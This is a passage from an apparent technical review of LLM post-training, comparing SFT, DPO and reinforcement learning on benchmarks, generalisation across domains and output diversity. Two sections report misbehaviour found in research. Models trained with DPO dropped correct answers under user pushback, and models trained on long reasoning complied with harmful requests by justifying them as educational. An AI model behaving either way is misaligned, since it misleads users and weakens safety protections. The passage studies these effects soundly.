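| Hard science questions (GPQA) | +7.9 | +6.6 | +2.8 | +1.9 | Rises |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | −1.2 | +14.2 | +7.3 | +6.1 | Mostly rises |
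| Mixed reasoning (BigBenchHard) | +18.3 | +13.1 | −0.4 | +0.3 | Rises in Instruct, flat in Think |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | +2.0 | +2.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | Rises slightly in Instruct, flat in Think |
| Explicit instructions (IFBench) | +1.9 | +6.6 | −1.7 | −2.6 | Rises in Instruct, falls in Think |
| Safety | +0.4 | −3.2 | +1.9 | +0.5 | Mixed |

Some of the smaller changes are within the noise. Repeated runs of the same model had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on GPQA and 1.2 on AlpacaEval. The large gains are well beyond that, and several are on tests with a definite right answer, so the improvement after SFT is more than a matter of taste.

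After the final stage of reinforcement learning, Instruct 32B's score on AIME 2025 rose from 23.3% to 57.9%, but its chat win rate fell from 69.7% to 59.8%. The chat win rate fell in three of the four models, and recall of facts fell in all four, leaving two of them below their level after SFT. Comparing only the finished model with the SFT model would hide the opposite effects that DPO and reinforcement learning had on these scores.

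DPO still helped when reinforcement learning followed it. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, the average score over ten benchmarks was 70.1 after SFT alone, 71.9 after SFT and reinforcement learning, and 74.1 when DPO was added between the two.

### The same answers, copied or compared

The DPO data contain answers from a strong model, so the Olmo models might have improved simply from exposure to them. *Olmo 3* tests this directly. Starting from an early 7-billion-parameter Think model that had finished SFT, the developers trained one version to copy the preferred answers, as in ordinary SFT, and another to prefer them to the rejected ones, using DPO.

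| | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on the preferred answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the same answers, paired with worse ones | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 75.2 |

Training the model to copy the preferred answers lowered every score, even though Qwen3 32B, which wrote them, averaged 83.2 on the same tests. The developers suspect that these answers were weaker than the demonstrations the model had already learned from. Pairing them with answers from a model that averaged 35.1 made them useful, because DPO trains the model on the difference between two answers, which can help even when neither is a good example to copy.

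This is stronger evidence than InstructGPT's win rate, since both kinds of training started from the same model and used the same preferred answers. But that model had already trained on more than two million demonstrations, and one with only a few thousand might gain a good deal from copying Qwen3 32B. DPO also lowered the score for following explicit instructions, slightly more than copying did.

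### Length and AI judges

The largest gains in the Olmo table are in chat, but they are also the hardest to interpret. AI judges tend to prefer longer answers, and larger models tend to write them, so both of Olmo's sources of preference pairs teach a model to write at length. To limit this, the developers dropped chat and multi-turn pairs whose answers differed by more than 100 tokens. The AlpacaEval figures also include a correction for length. Neither step corrects for other features a judge might like, such as a confident tone, and the previous section described a case where penalising length made a model more confident and less accurate.

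Training and testing also overlap somewhat, because GPT-4.1 chose many of the pairs for the Instruct models and AlpacaEval normally uses an OpenAI model as its judge. A model could therefore raise its win rate by learning what such judges score highly. The Think models, which had no pairs judged by GPT-4.1, gained 7 to 10 points in chat win rate, compared with 22 to 28 for the Instruct models. The shared judge may explain some of this difference, but the Think models also started from higher scores and had less room to improve.

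Tests with checkable answers avoid the problem of the judge, but answer length can still affect their scores. The Olmo developers note that scores on AIME and MATH, another set of maths problems, increase as answers get longer. Some of the Instruct models' gain in maths may therefore come from writing out more of the working. Users still get more correct answers, but they wait longer for them, and long answers to simple questions are a nuisance. To avoid long-winded models, the developers gave such tests less weight when checkpoints had tied average scores. They also tried the models by hand, and carried forward one DPO checkpoint with a slightly lower average because it seemed better in conversation.

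### Right answers given up under pressure

A benchmark score can rise while a model becomes less reliable in conversation. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B Instruct switched from a correct answer to a wrong one when the user objected, for example by writing "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". On 1,000 MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly, it switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate changed little after the later reinforcement learning. The same DPO stage raised the model's MMLU score by two points.

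The preference data contained no examples of this behaviour. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the user was asking for a real correction. Blank and colleagues trace the effect to the models that wrote the answers. Qwen3 32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. When one model writes all the preferred answers and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

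$$r(y) = \log \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the preferred and the rejected model give to an answer. DPO then favours whatever the preferred model does more often, including habits that nobody meant to reward. Across 15 models trained on different pairs, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in explained about three-quarters of the variation in how often the trained model gave in.

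Swapping the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, reduced the rate to 0.6%. SFT on the preferred answers raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did. The contrast between preferred and rejected answers made DPO better than SFT on maths and coding, but it also made DPO pass on more of this fault.

A preference stage doesn't always have this effect. The rate fell slightly after DPO in Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model, whose preference pairs came from many models and an AI judge. The rate more than doubled when Blank and colleagues kept Tülu's prompts but replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B.

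## Generalisation of chat models to new inputs, and its cost in variety

InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate came from prompts much like those in its training data, but chat assistants also get requests unlike any they were trained on. When Stiennon and colleagues tested their Reddit-trained models on news articles, training on human feedback still helped. Two later studies repeated this test with other models and methods, and also measured how much the summaries varied. In both, preference training usually made the news summaries better but less varied, while its effect on the generalisation gap was inconsistent.

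### Absolute performance and the generalisation gap

The simplest test of generalisation is how well a model does on a new kind of input. The generalisation gap instead subtracts that score from the model's score on inputs like its training data:

$$G = P_{\text{familiar}} - P_{\text{new}}$$

These two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose a judge compares human-written summaries with summaries from two models trained on Reddit posts.

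| | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Model B | 50% | 48% | 2 points |

Model A is the better choice for news summaries, although model B has a much smaller gap between its performance on Reddit posts and on news. The gap still matters because it shows how much of model A's skill depends on the text looking like Reddit. Model A might fall behind model B on text that is even less like Reddit than news is.

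The gap in a model's win rate between two domains also depends on the answers the judge compares the model's with. Suppose human-written summaries of news are one point better on the Bradley-Terry scale than those of Reddit posts, while the models' own summaries are equally good in both domains. A model that won 50% of comparisons on Reddit would win 27% on news, a gap of 23 percentage points, and one that won 90% would win 77%, a gap of 13. If the human-written answers are weaker in the new domain, the gap can be negative.

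For unseen prompts of a familiar kind, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper limit on how far a model trained with RLHF falls short of the best possible one. The limit shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training prompts, so four times as many prompts roughly halve it. The proof assumes that the true reward is known, that it is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and answer, and that more prompts cover those features increasingly well. It therefore leaves out errors in the reward model, and it doesn't apply to a move from Reddit to news.

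### Measuring variety

Per-input diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ, averaged over prompts. Across-input diversity compares answers to different prompts, using one answer from each. If $D$ is a measure of how much a set of texts differ, and $y_{i,k}$ is the $k$th answer to prompt $i$, then

$$D_{\text{per-input}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,K}), \qquad D_{\text{across-input}} = D(y_{1,1}, y_{2,1}, \dots, y_{N,1})$$

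A model has low per-input diversity if it gives the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, such as the same café name or the same story. Its across-input diversity can still be high, because a café name is very different from a story. Across-input diversity falls when a model uses the same style or structure for every prompt.

Both studies used three choices of $D$. The word-level measure, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, counts the different runs of one to five words in the texts and corrects for length. The semantic measure uses Sentence-BERT, a network that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This measure is 1 minus the average similarity, so it is 0 when all the texts mean the same. The logical measure uses a model that classifies whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and the score is higher when there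 are more contradictions and fewer implications.

| Pair of answers | Word-level | Semantic | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The shop shuts at noon" and "It closes at twelve" | High | Low | Low |
| "The shop shuts at noon" and "The shop shuts at nine" | Low | Low | High |

Real models can show the first pattern. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that semantic diversity fell from 0.32 in a base model to 0.12 or less in its finished versions, while word-level diversity held steady or rose, so the finished models were expressing the same content in different words.

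None of these measures accounts for quality, so a model can score highly by writing bad answers that differ from one another. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of diversity research, describes a 2025 coding study that took quality into account. In that study, models trained on preferences varied their wording less than SFT models but produced a wider range of working programs, mainly because more of their programs worked.

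### LLaMA 7B on news and unfamiliar instructions

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) compared SFT, RLHF with PPO, and best-of-16 sampling, mainly on LLaMA 7B, a base model from 2023. Best-of-16 draws 16 answers from the SFT model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Because this requires no further training of the SFT model, it helps separate the effect of choosing answers by reward score from the effect of reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared the answers with reference answers.

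The summarisation models were trained on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit data and tested on Reddit posts and news articles. Best-of-16 did best on both, followed by RLHF and then SFT. All three did worse on news than on Reddit, and the size of this drop, the generalisation gap, was similar for each.

The reward model generalised well from Reddit posts to news. It picked the summary that people preferred 75.8% of the time for Reddit posts and 71.6% for news, where people also agree with one another less often (about 66% of the time, compared with 70%). Yet best-of-16's performance fell as much on news as SFT's did. Kirk and colleagues infer that the whole drop came from the SFT model, which wrote the 16 candidates that the reward model had to choose from.

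The instruction-following models were existing ones from AlpacaFarm, a research project. Its SFT model had learned from answers by text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that had itself gone through RLHF, so the comparison is less clean than it looks. The preference data came from people who compared the SFT model's answers.

Kirk and colleagues tested these models on three sets of instructions. The first came from the same process as the training instructions. The second, AlpacaEval, collects instructions from several public datasets and differs less from the training instructions than the third set does. The third set was the hardest. Each of its instructions combined several related steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today.

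RLHF did best on all three sets. Every method had about the same generalisation gap on AlpacaEval. But when GPT-4 compared the models' answers directly, RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions. RLHF's performance also fell much less than SFT's on the multi-step instructions.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage may grow as inputs become less familiar. But the move from Reddit to news is also a large change, and RLHF's gap there was no smaller than SFT's. RLHF models also tended to write longer answers, which could help them follow instructions with several parts and score better with an AI judge that favours length.

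The evidence on news also depends heavily on GPT-4's judgement. As a check, people judged summaries of 25 inputs from each test set. GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's news summaries to the human-written ones 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time, but the human judges preferred each model's summaries 30% of the time. With so few articles, that disagreement may be due to chance.

### Sixteen summaries of the same post

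Kirk and colleagues measured diversity by sampling 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs. They also trained models from the older OPT family on parts of the Reddit data. The table gives average scores for the largest one they trained, which has 6.7 billion parameters.

| | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Per-input, word-level | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Per-input, semantic | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Across-input, word-level | 0.87 | 0.87 |
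| Across-input, semantic | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The RLHF model wrote almost the same summary of a post every time, but its summaries of different posts varied as much as the SFT model's. As with the café names, only someone who asked for several alternatives would notice the loss of variety.

LLaMA 7B also lost much of its per-input diversity in words and meaning, though not in logic. Its across-input diversity fell slightly, which Kirk and colleagues consider the first rigorous evidence that RLHF makes a model's answers to different prompts more alike. Across-input diversity in meaning also fell in most of the smaller OPT models, for example from 0.74 to 0.70 in the 2.7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-16 kept roughly the same across-input diversity as SFT in words and meaning, so the reward model's preferences can't fully explain LLaMA's drop in diversity.

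These results are all for summaries. In early tests on instruction following, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between the methods. They suspect that the measures, which were designed for short texts, don't work well on long answers. Another possible reason is that the SFT model was trained on text-davinci-003's answers, so it may already have learned to answer like an RLHF model.

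When Kirk and colleagues tried KL penalty coefficients $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1, the models with stronger penalties wrote summaries that were generally worse and less varied for each post. The formula for the optimal model predicts that a stronger penalty increases variety when the SFT model is more varied than the RLHF model, so training probably stopped well short of that optimum.

### Six training methods on newer models

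Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, repeated the move from Reddit to news with two newer base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They compared SFT, DPO and PPO with three other preference methods:

- KTO learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs.
- ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss, which combines the two stages in one.
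- GRPO trains on the model's own answers, like PPO, but compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

An AI judge, GPT-5-nano, compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned only on Reddit data.

| Training | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
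| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 25.7 |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |

DPO, GRPO and PPO did about equally well on news, and all three did far better than SFT. The gaps between their Reddit and news results differ because their Reddit results varied so much. PPO's gap is negative partly because PPO made the model worse at summarising Reddit posts than the SFT model it started from. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this partly to forgetting caused by unstable training.

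They describe DPO as over-specialised to Reddit. Its fall is large even on the Bradley-Terry scale, at 1.9 points compared with 1.0 for SFT, so it isn't just a product of measuring in percentages. But by these win rates, the DPO model is almost as good as the GRPO model on news and much better on Reddit.

DPO did not do consistently well on news, though. Karouzos and colleagues ran DPO on Reddit data both with and without SFT beforehand. The run not shown in the table won 85.2% of comparisons on Reddit posts but only 38.3% on news, barely more than SFT alone.

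The researchers think the gaps arise because DPO, KTO and ORPO train on a fixed set of answers and keep strengthening whatever distinguishes the preferred ones, including features that matter only on Reddit, while GRPO and PPO train on new answers that the model generates during training.

OLMo-3-7B doesn't fit this explanation well. With Reddit data only, the gap was about 1 point for DPO, 4 for SFT and 8 for GRPO. GRPO raised the win rate on news from about 39% to 43%, a much smaller gain than Llama's.

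OLMo is also a real example of a model whose gap grew while it became much better at summarising both Reddit posts and news. After SFT on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries, it won 41.5% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 40.4% on news, a gap of 1.1 points. Adding DPO on Reddit preferences raised these to 87.8% and 66.9%, a gap of 20.9 points.

### From engineering to cooking, and from hacking to violence

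Karouzos and colleagues also tested a smaller change of subject, training models on answers from Reddit's AskEngineers forum and testing them on questions from AskCulinary. Neither SFT nor DPO made much difference for Llama. The base model won 61.4% of comparisons on cooking questions, the SFT model 60.1% and the DPO model 61.5%.

The judge's scores may understate the problem. When the question was why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the answer from a model trained on engineering answers was mostly about how the vegetables soak up fat and prevent smoke and fires. Answers from models also trained on cooking answers were more about flavour, stock and gravy. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalise engineering jargon, the scores of models trained only on AskEngineers fell by three to four points.

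In a third test, models learned to respond safely to requests about cybercrime and were then tested on requests about violence and physical harm. The safety score was the share of responses that OpenAI's moderation system didn't flag. The Llama base model scored 32.9%. SFT on the cybercrime data raised scores only to around 40%, and GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime reached 39.5%, so the preference stage added little or nothing. On OLMo, KTO without prior SFT reached 76.5%, compared with 58.1% for DPO.

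### Demonstrations from the new domain

For Llama, better demonstrations helped as much as a preference stage. SFT on Reddit summaries alone gave a 36.1% win rate on news. Including human-written news summaries in the training data raised it to 57.3%, about the level that DPO, GRPO and PPO reached with Reddit data alone.

The order of the demonstrations mattered almost as much. SFT on news and then Reddit gave 56.4% on news, while the reverse order gave 35.2%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that training on news last made the model lose some of the summarising skill it had learned from Reddit.

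The best result on news came from SFT without a preference stage. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model, wrote new summaries of the news articles, and Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on them. The fine-tuned model won 83.4% of comparisons, and 83.7% when trained on only a tenth of the data. DPO with the same summaries as the preferred answers and the human-written ones as the rejected answers reached 78.5%.

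These figures partly reflect the preferences of the judge, GPT-5-nano. In a sample of training pairs, it chose the larger model's news summary over the human-written one 96.5% of the time. A model could therefore win most comparisons just by sounding like the larger model.

To separate the teacher's quality from the subject matter, Karouzos and colleagues also had the teacher summarise Reddit posts.

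| SFT data | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written Reddit summaries | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| Teacher's Reddit summaries | 72.4% | 44.2% |
| Teacher's news summaries | 95.7% | 83.4% |

Training on better Reddit summaries added 8 points on news, and switching to news summaries added another 39. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from training on the right domain. But the model trained on news summaries also did much better on Reddit posts than the one trained on the same teacher's Reddit summaries. Matching the domain can't explain that, so the news summaries must have had some other advantage. They may have been longer or more thorough.

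### Variety at a given level of quality

Karouzos and colleagues measured the per-input diversity of Llama-3.1-8B's summaries of news articles, again with 16 summaries for each of 500 articles. On their logical scale, a score of 1 means that contradictions and implications balance out.

| Training data | Method | Win rate on news | Word-level | Semantic | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, human-written | SFT | 36.1% | 0.86 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
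| Reddit, human-written | DPO | 58.1% | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Reddit, human-written | PPO | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.21 | 1.07 |
| Reddit, human-written | GRPO | 58.8% | 0.68 | 0.35 | 1.08 |
| Reddit and news, human-written | SFT | 57.3% | 0.87 | 0.31 | 1.10 |
| News, written by the teacher | SFT | 83.4% | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| News, written by the teacher | GRPO | 80.2% | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

With Reddit data, every preference method in the table produced summaries that varied less in wording and meaning than those from SFT. But the SFT model was also much worse at summarising news, so some of its variety probably came from making different mistakes. The SFT model that had also seen news summaries is a fairer comparison, because it won about as often as the GRPO model. The GRPO model's summaries varied less in wording than that SFT model's (0.68 compared with 0.87) but slightly more in meaning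 (0.35 compared with 0.31).

Training on the teacher's summaries reduced variety the most. SFT on them gave a semantic diversity of only 0.07, far below that of any preference method that used human-written data. DPO, KTO and ORPO on the teacher's data gave almost the same figure. The models had learned a template in which a summary began "The article discusses" and went on to what "the author" argues or describes. About 10% of their summaries followed it, close to the teacher's 10.5%, compared with about 0.2% of the human-written ones. The judge saw one summary at a time, so it couldn't detect the repetition.

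In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) confirmed across several models that SFT can also reduce the variety of a model's answers in less extreme conditions.

With the teacher's data, PPO and GRPO kept more variety than the other methods. Karouzos and colleagues think this is because the models trained on their own answers and the KL penalty limited their shift towards the teacher's template. But with Reddit data, PPO produced the least semantic variety of all the methods, so training on a model's own answers doesn't reliably protect variety.

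Less variety can be good in summaries. If two summaries of an article contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so the lower scores for logical variety may reflect greater consistency. The loss of variety would matter much more to someone asking for story ideas.

### When preference training generalises better

In both studies, PPO produced better but less varied news summaries than SFT on Reddit data did. Both used the same Reddit data and the same collection of news articles, so this is evidence about only one change of domain. PPO and SFT had similar gaps in Kirk and colleagues' experiments, but in Karouzos and colleagues' the gap was 23.5 points for SFT and −15.4 for PPO. The studies used different base models and KL penalty strengths, and trained different parts of the network. A method's gap in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to its gap in another.

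Preference training probably helps on new inputs when people want the same things from the answers as they did in training. A good summary covers the main points of either a Reddit post or a news article, and Kirk and colleagues' reward model judged news summaries well after training on Reddit ones. A reward model that has learned to recognise a safe answer about hacking may not recognise one about violence, which would explain why GRPO helped Llama so little in the safety test.

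The comparison depends just as much on the SFT data. A preference stage seems to help most when the demonstrations come from a different domain than the new inputs, and much less when they cover the new domain. Research on reasoning tasks is consistent with this. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that SFT could match or exceed reinforcement learning when its prompts were varied enough, and *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that SFT generalises to problems whose solution methods its data cover well.

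Developers of a general chat assistant can't collect demonstrations for every kind of request, which is a good reason to add a preference stage. Kirk and colleagues suggest RLHF for chatbots, whose users often ask for unexpected things, and SFT for uses that need many different outputs, such as story generation. Karouzos and colleagues' results suggest that this advice depends on the source of the demonstrations. SFT kept its variety when people had written them, but lost nearly all of it when a single model had.

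## The dispute over whether supervised training memorises

Much of the evidence that SFT generalises poorly comes from puzzles and mathematics, not chat. In these experiments a program checks each answer and usually gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, with no human comparisons or reward model. The results apply directly to SFT and only by analogy to RLHF, which also trains a model on its own answers but scores them with an imperfect model of what people prefer.

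### A card game with new rules

The debate got its slogan from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which trains models on two tasks and then tests them with a changed rule in the prompt. In a card game, the model has to make 24 from the numbers on four cards, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model follows written directions through a city. It moves by compass direction, such as "northeast", during training, and has to use relative directions, such as "slightly left", in the test.

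Suppose the cards are 4, 4, jack and queen. Under the training rule, which counts every face card as 10, (10 × 10 − 4) ÷ 4 makes 24. If the jack is instead worth 11 and the queen 12, the same formula makes 32, and the model has to find a different one, such as 11 + 12 + 4 ÷ 4. A model that still counts face cards as 10 will fail however good its arithmetic is.

Chu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal computation for each. The table shows success under the changed rules, measured for navigation as the share of individual steps that were correct.

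| Task | Starting model | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, cards shown in an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text only | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Changes in appearance had a similar effect. Reinforcement learning on black suits raised success with red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT on black suits lowered it to 13.7%.

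The harm from SFT is clearer here than the benefit of reinforcement learning, which still left the model failing about 85% of the card games under the new rule. That benefit also depended on letting the model try again after feedback from a checker on what was wrong with its answer. In the text version, reinforcement learning raised the success rate under the new rule by about six percentage points with up to ten tries, but by only half a point with one.

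"Memorizes" is also a stronger word than these results support. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but a model can fail under a new rule without copying anything.

Their experiments also show that reinforcement learning needed SFT. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling answers from which the checker couldn't extract a solution to reward. They note that other base models may not have this problem. Reinforcement learning also couldn't correct a heavily overtrained SFT model, which kept playing by the training rule.

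### Fixed prompts and missing reasoning

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* repeats the card game with two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and adds Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. SFT models again did badly when the instructions changed. To find out why, the researchers gave the models new instructions but scored their answers by the original ones. Llama succeeded in 68% of card games, almost as often as with the original instructions (71%). In Sokoban, both models succeeded at least 90% of the time.

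The models had therefore learned to solve puzzles they had never seen, which isn't memorisation in the ordinary sense. But they hadn't learned to read the rules, because the rules were the same in every training example. Something similar may explain why O'Neill and colleagues' models got worse at following explicit instructions after training on a single business task.

If so, varying the rules during training should help. For Sokoban, the researchers replaced "up", "down", "left" and "right" with random words, chose new ones for each example, and stated their meanings in the prompt. When the test used numbers as commands, Qwen's success rate was 89%, compared with zero after ordinary SFT. Its success rate with the original commands fell from 98% to 91%.

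In the card game, varied prompts solved only part of the problem. The table shows Llama's success rates. "Answers only" means the demonstrations gave the final formula without the reasoning behind it.

| Training | Original rule | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| SFT, answers only, varied prompts | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
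| SFT with reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| SFT with reasoning, varied prompts | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| Brief SFT, then reinforcement learning | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

Varied prompts taught the model to accept a new value for the face cards, but they hardly helped under the rule Chu and colleagues had tested. That rule also introduces numbers above 10, which the model hadn't practised with. Demonstrations that included the reasoning solved most of this problem, even without varied prompts.

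This comparison isn't entirely fair to reinforcement learning. The demonstrations with reasoning came from Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so the SFT models that copied them also depended on reinforcement learning. Llama also reached only 43% in Sokoban after reinforcement learning, even with the original commands. The results show that a model trained only by copying can follow new rules, but they are weaker evidence that a developer could do without reinforcement learning altogether.

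### Training time, data and model strength

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that many reported failures of SFT come from stopping training too early, using poor data or starting with a weak model. They fine-tuned base models on about 20,000 maths problems with long reasoning written by Qwen3-32B, then tested the models on other subjects.

After one epoch, Qwen3-14B was much better at maths but had improved little elsewhere, and some of its scores were below the base model's. This is consistent with the claim that supervised training memorises. Over eight epochs, however, several of the scores outside maths fell and then rose above their starting level. Answers were longest when scores were lowest, and became shorter as the scores recovered. The model seems to have copied the length of the demonstrations before it learned to reason well.

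The choice of data mattered just as much. The table shows Qwen3-14B's scores after eight epochs on different datasets of about the same size.

| Training data | Maths (MATH500) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) | Explicit instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Maths solutions with long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
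| The same solutions without the reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Human-written solutions to the same problems | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Long reasoning about an arithmetic game | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The human-written solutions were short and often skipped steps, and training on them made the model worse even at maths. A researcher who used only those solutions would have concluded that SFT generalises badly. Training on the arithmetic game improved the model's performance in science and programming, although the game contains neither. Ren and colleagues think the model learned general habits from it, such as checking its work and backtracking from dead ends. Weaker models benefited less. After training on the long maths reasoning, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every test, and its answers stayed long.

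Persistence also generalised to harmful requests. After training on long reasoning, models complied with such requests more often, sometimes after justifying the request as "for educational purposes". Ren and colleagues found such self-justification in 67% of responses, compared with 31% after training on the same solutions without the reasoning and 6% for the base model.

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. With the same base model, problems and number of updates, SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, while results on general abilities were mixed. They don't take this as a general advantage for SFT, because the total computation differed and GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward. SFT also had the benefit of reasoning written by a larger model.

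### Giving SFT as many answers

In a typical comparison, SFT trains on one correct answer to each problem, while reinforcement learning may generate eight. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* tests SFT with as many. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and averaged its scores on 12 tests of other kinds of reasoning. The base model averaged 33.8, and reinforcement learning raised this to 43.8.

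| Source of the SFT answers | One correct answer per problem | As many answers as reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, a stronger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

The larger datasets had about 138,000 answers. They included some 99,000 wrong ones because reinforcement learning also trains on failed attempts. SFT on the 39,600 correct answers alone performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning. Adding the wrong answers improved the results further, possibly because they contained some correct steps.

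SFT's lead of 0.6 points is best read as a tie, because it is about as large as the standard error of the difference, and that standard error doesn't include variation between training runs. The result with Qwen3-8B-Base is also best read as a tie, since the best mixture scored 42.6 and reinforcement learning 42.5.

Training on more answers to each problem may help because they show more ways to solve it. The researchers used another model to label the solution methods in each answer and found 138 methods. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used rare methods more often in the tests. This might also explain why eight passes over one answer per problem worked less well than one pass over eight different answers. For long reasoning, Ren and colleagues found that eight passes over 2,500 problems did better than one pass over 20,000. The two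 results may not conflict, because Ren and colleagues varied the number of problems rather than the number of answers to each.

The best mixture took 90% of its answers from the model already trained with reinforcement learning. With the same number of answers from Qwen3-14B alone, SFT finished seven points behind. A developer would therefore have to run reinforcement learning first to match it this way. The experiment is useful mainly for separating the effect of the training data from that of the training method, and most of the advantage came from the data.

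Some of the original gap may also come from how the models formatted their answers. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where guessing would score about 10%. It probably wasn't giving its answers in the required format. Without MMLU-Pro and a variant of it, reinforcement learning's lead over that model shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0.

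Reinforcement learning also filters out some training problems. GRPO learns by comparing a model's answers to the same problem, so it learns nothing from problems where all the answers are right or all are wrong. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) argues that the resulting focus on problems of medium difficulty explains part of reinforcement learning's advantage in models that process images and text, and proposes filtering SFT data to get the same benefit.

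### Keeping old skills

A model can learn a skill that generalises to new problems while forgetting other skills. Ren and colleagues point out that many comparisons of SFT and reinforcement learning measure this forgetting rather than whether new skills generalise. The case for reinforcement learning is stronger on forgetting than on generalisation.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model on maths, science questions or the use of software tools. They tried dozens of settings to compare SFT and reinforcement learning at the same level of new skill. Scores on six unrelated benchmarks barely changed with reinforcement learning, but fell with SFT as the new skill improved, most sharply for maths. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Lowering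 the learning rate reduced forgetting with SFT, but the model then learned less of the new task.

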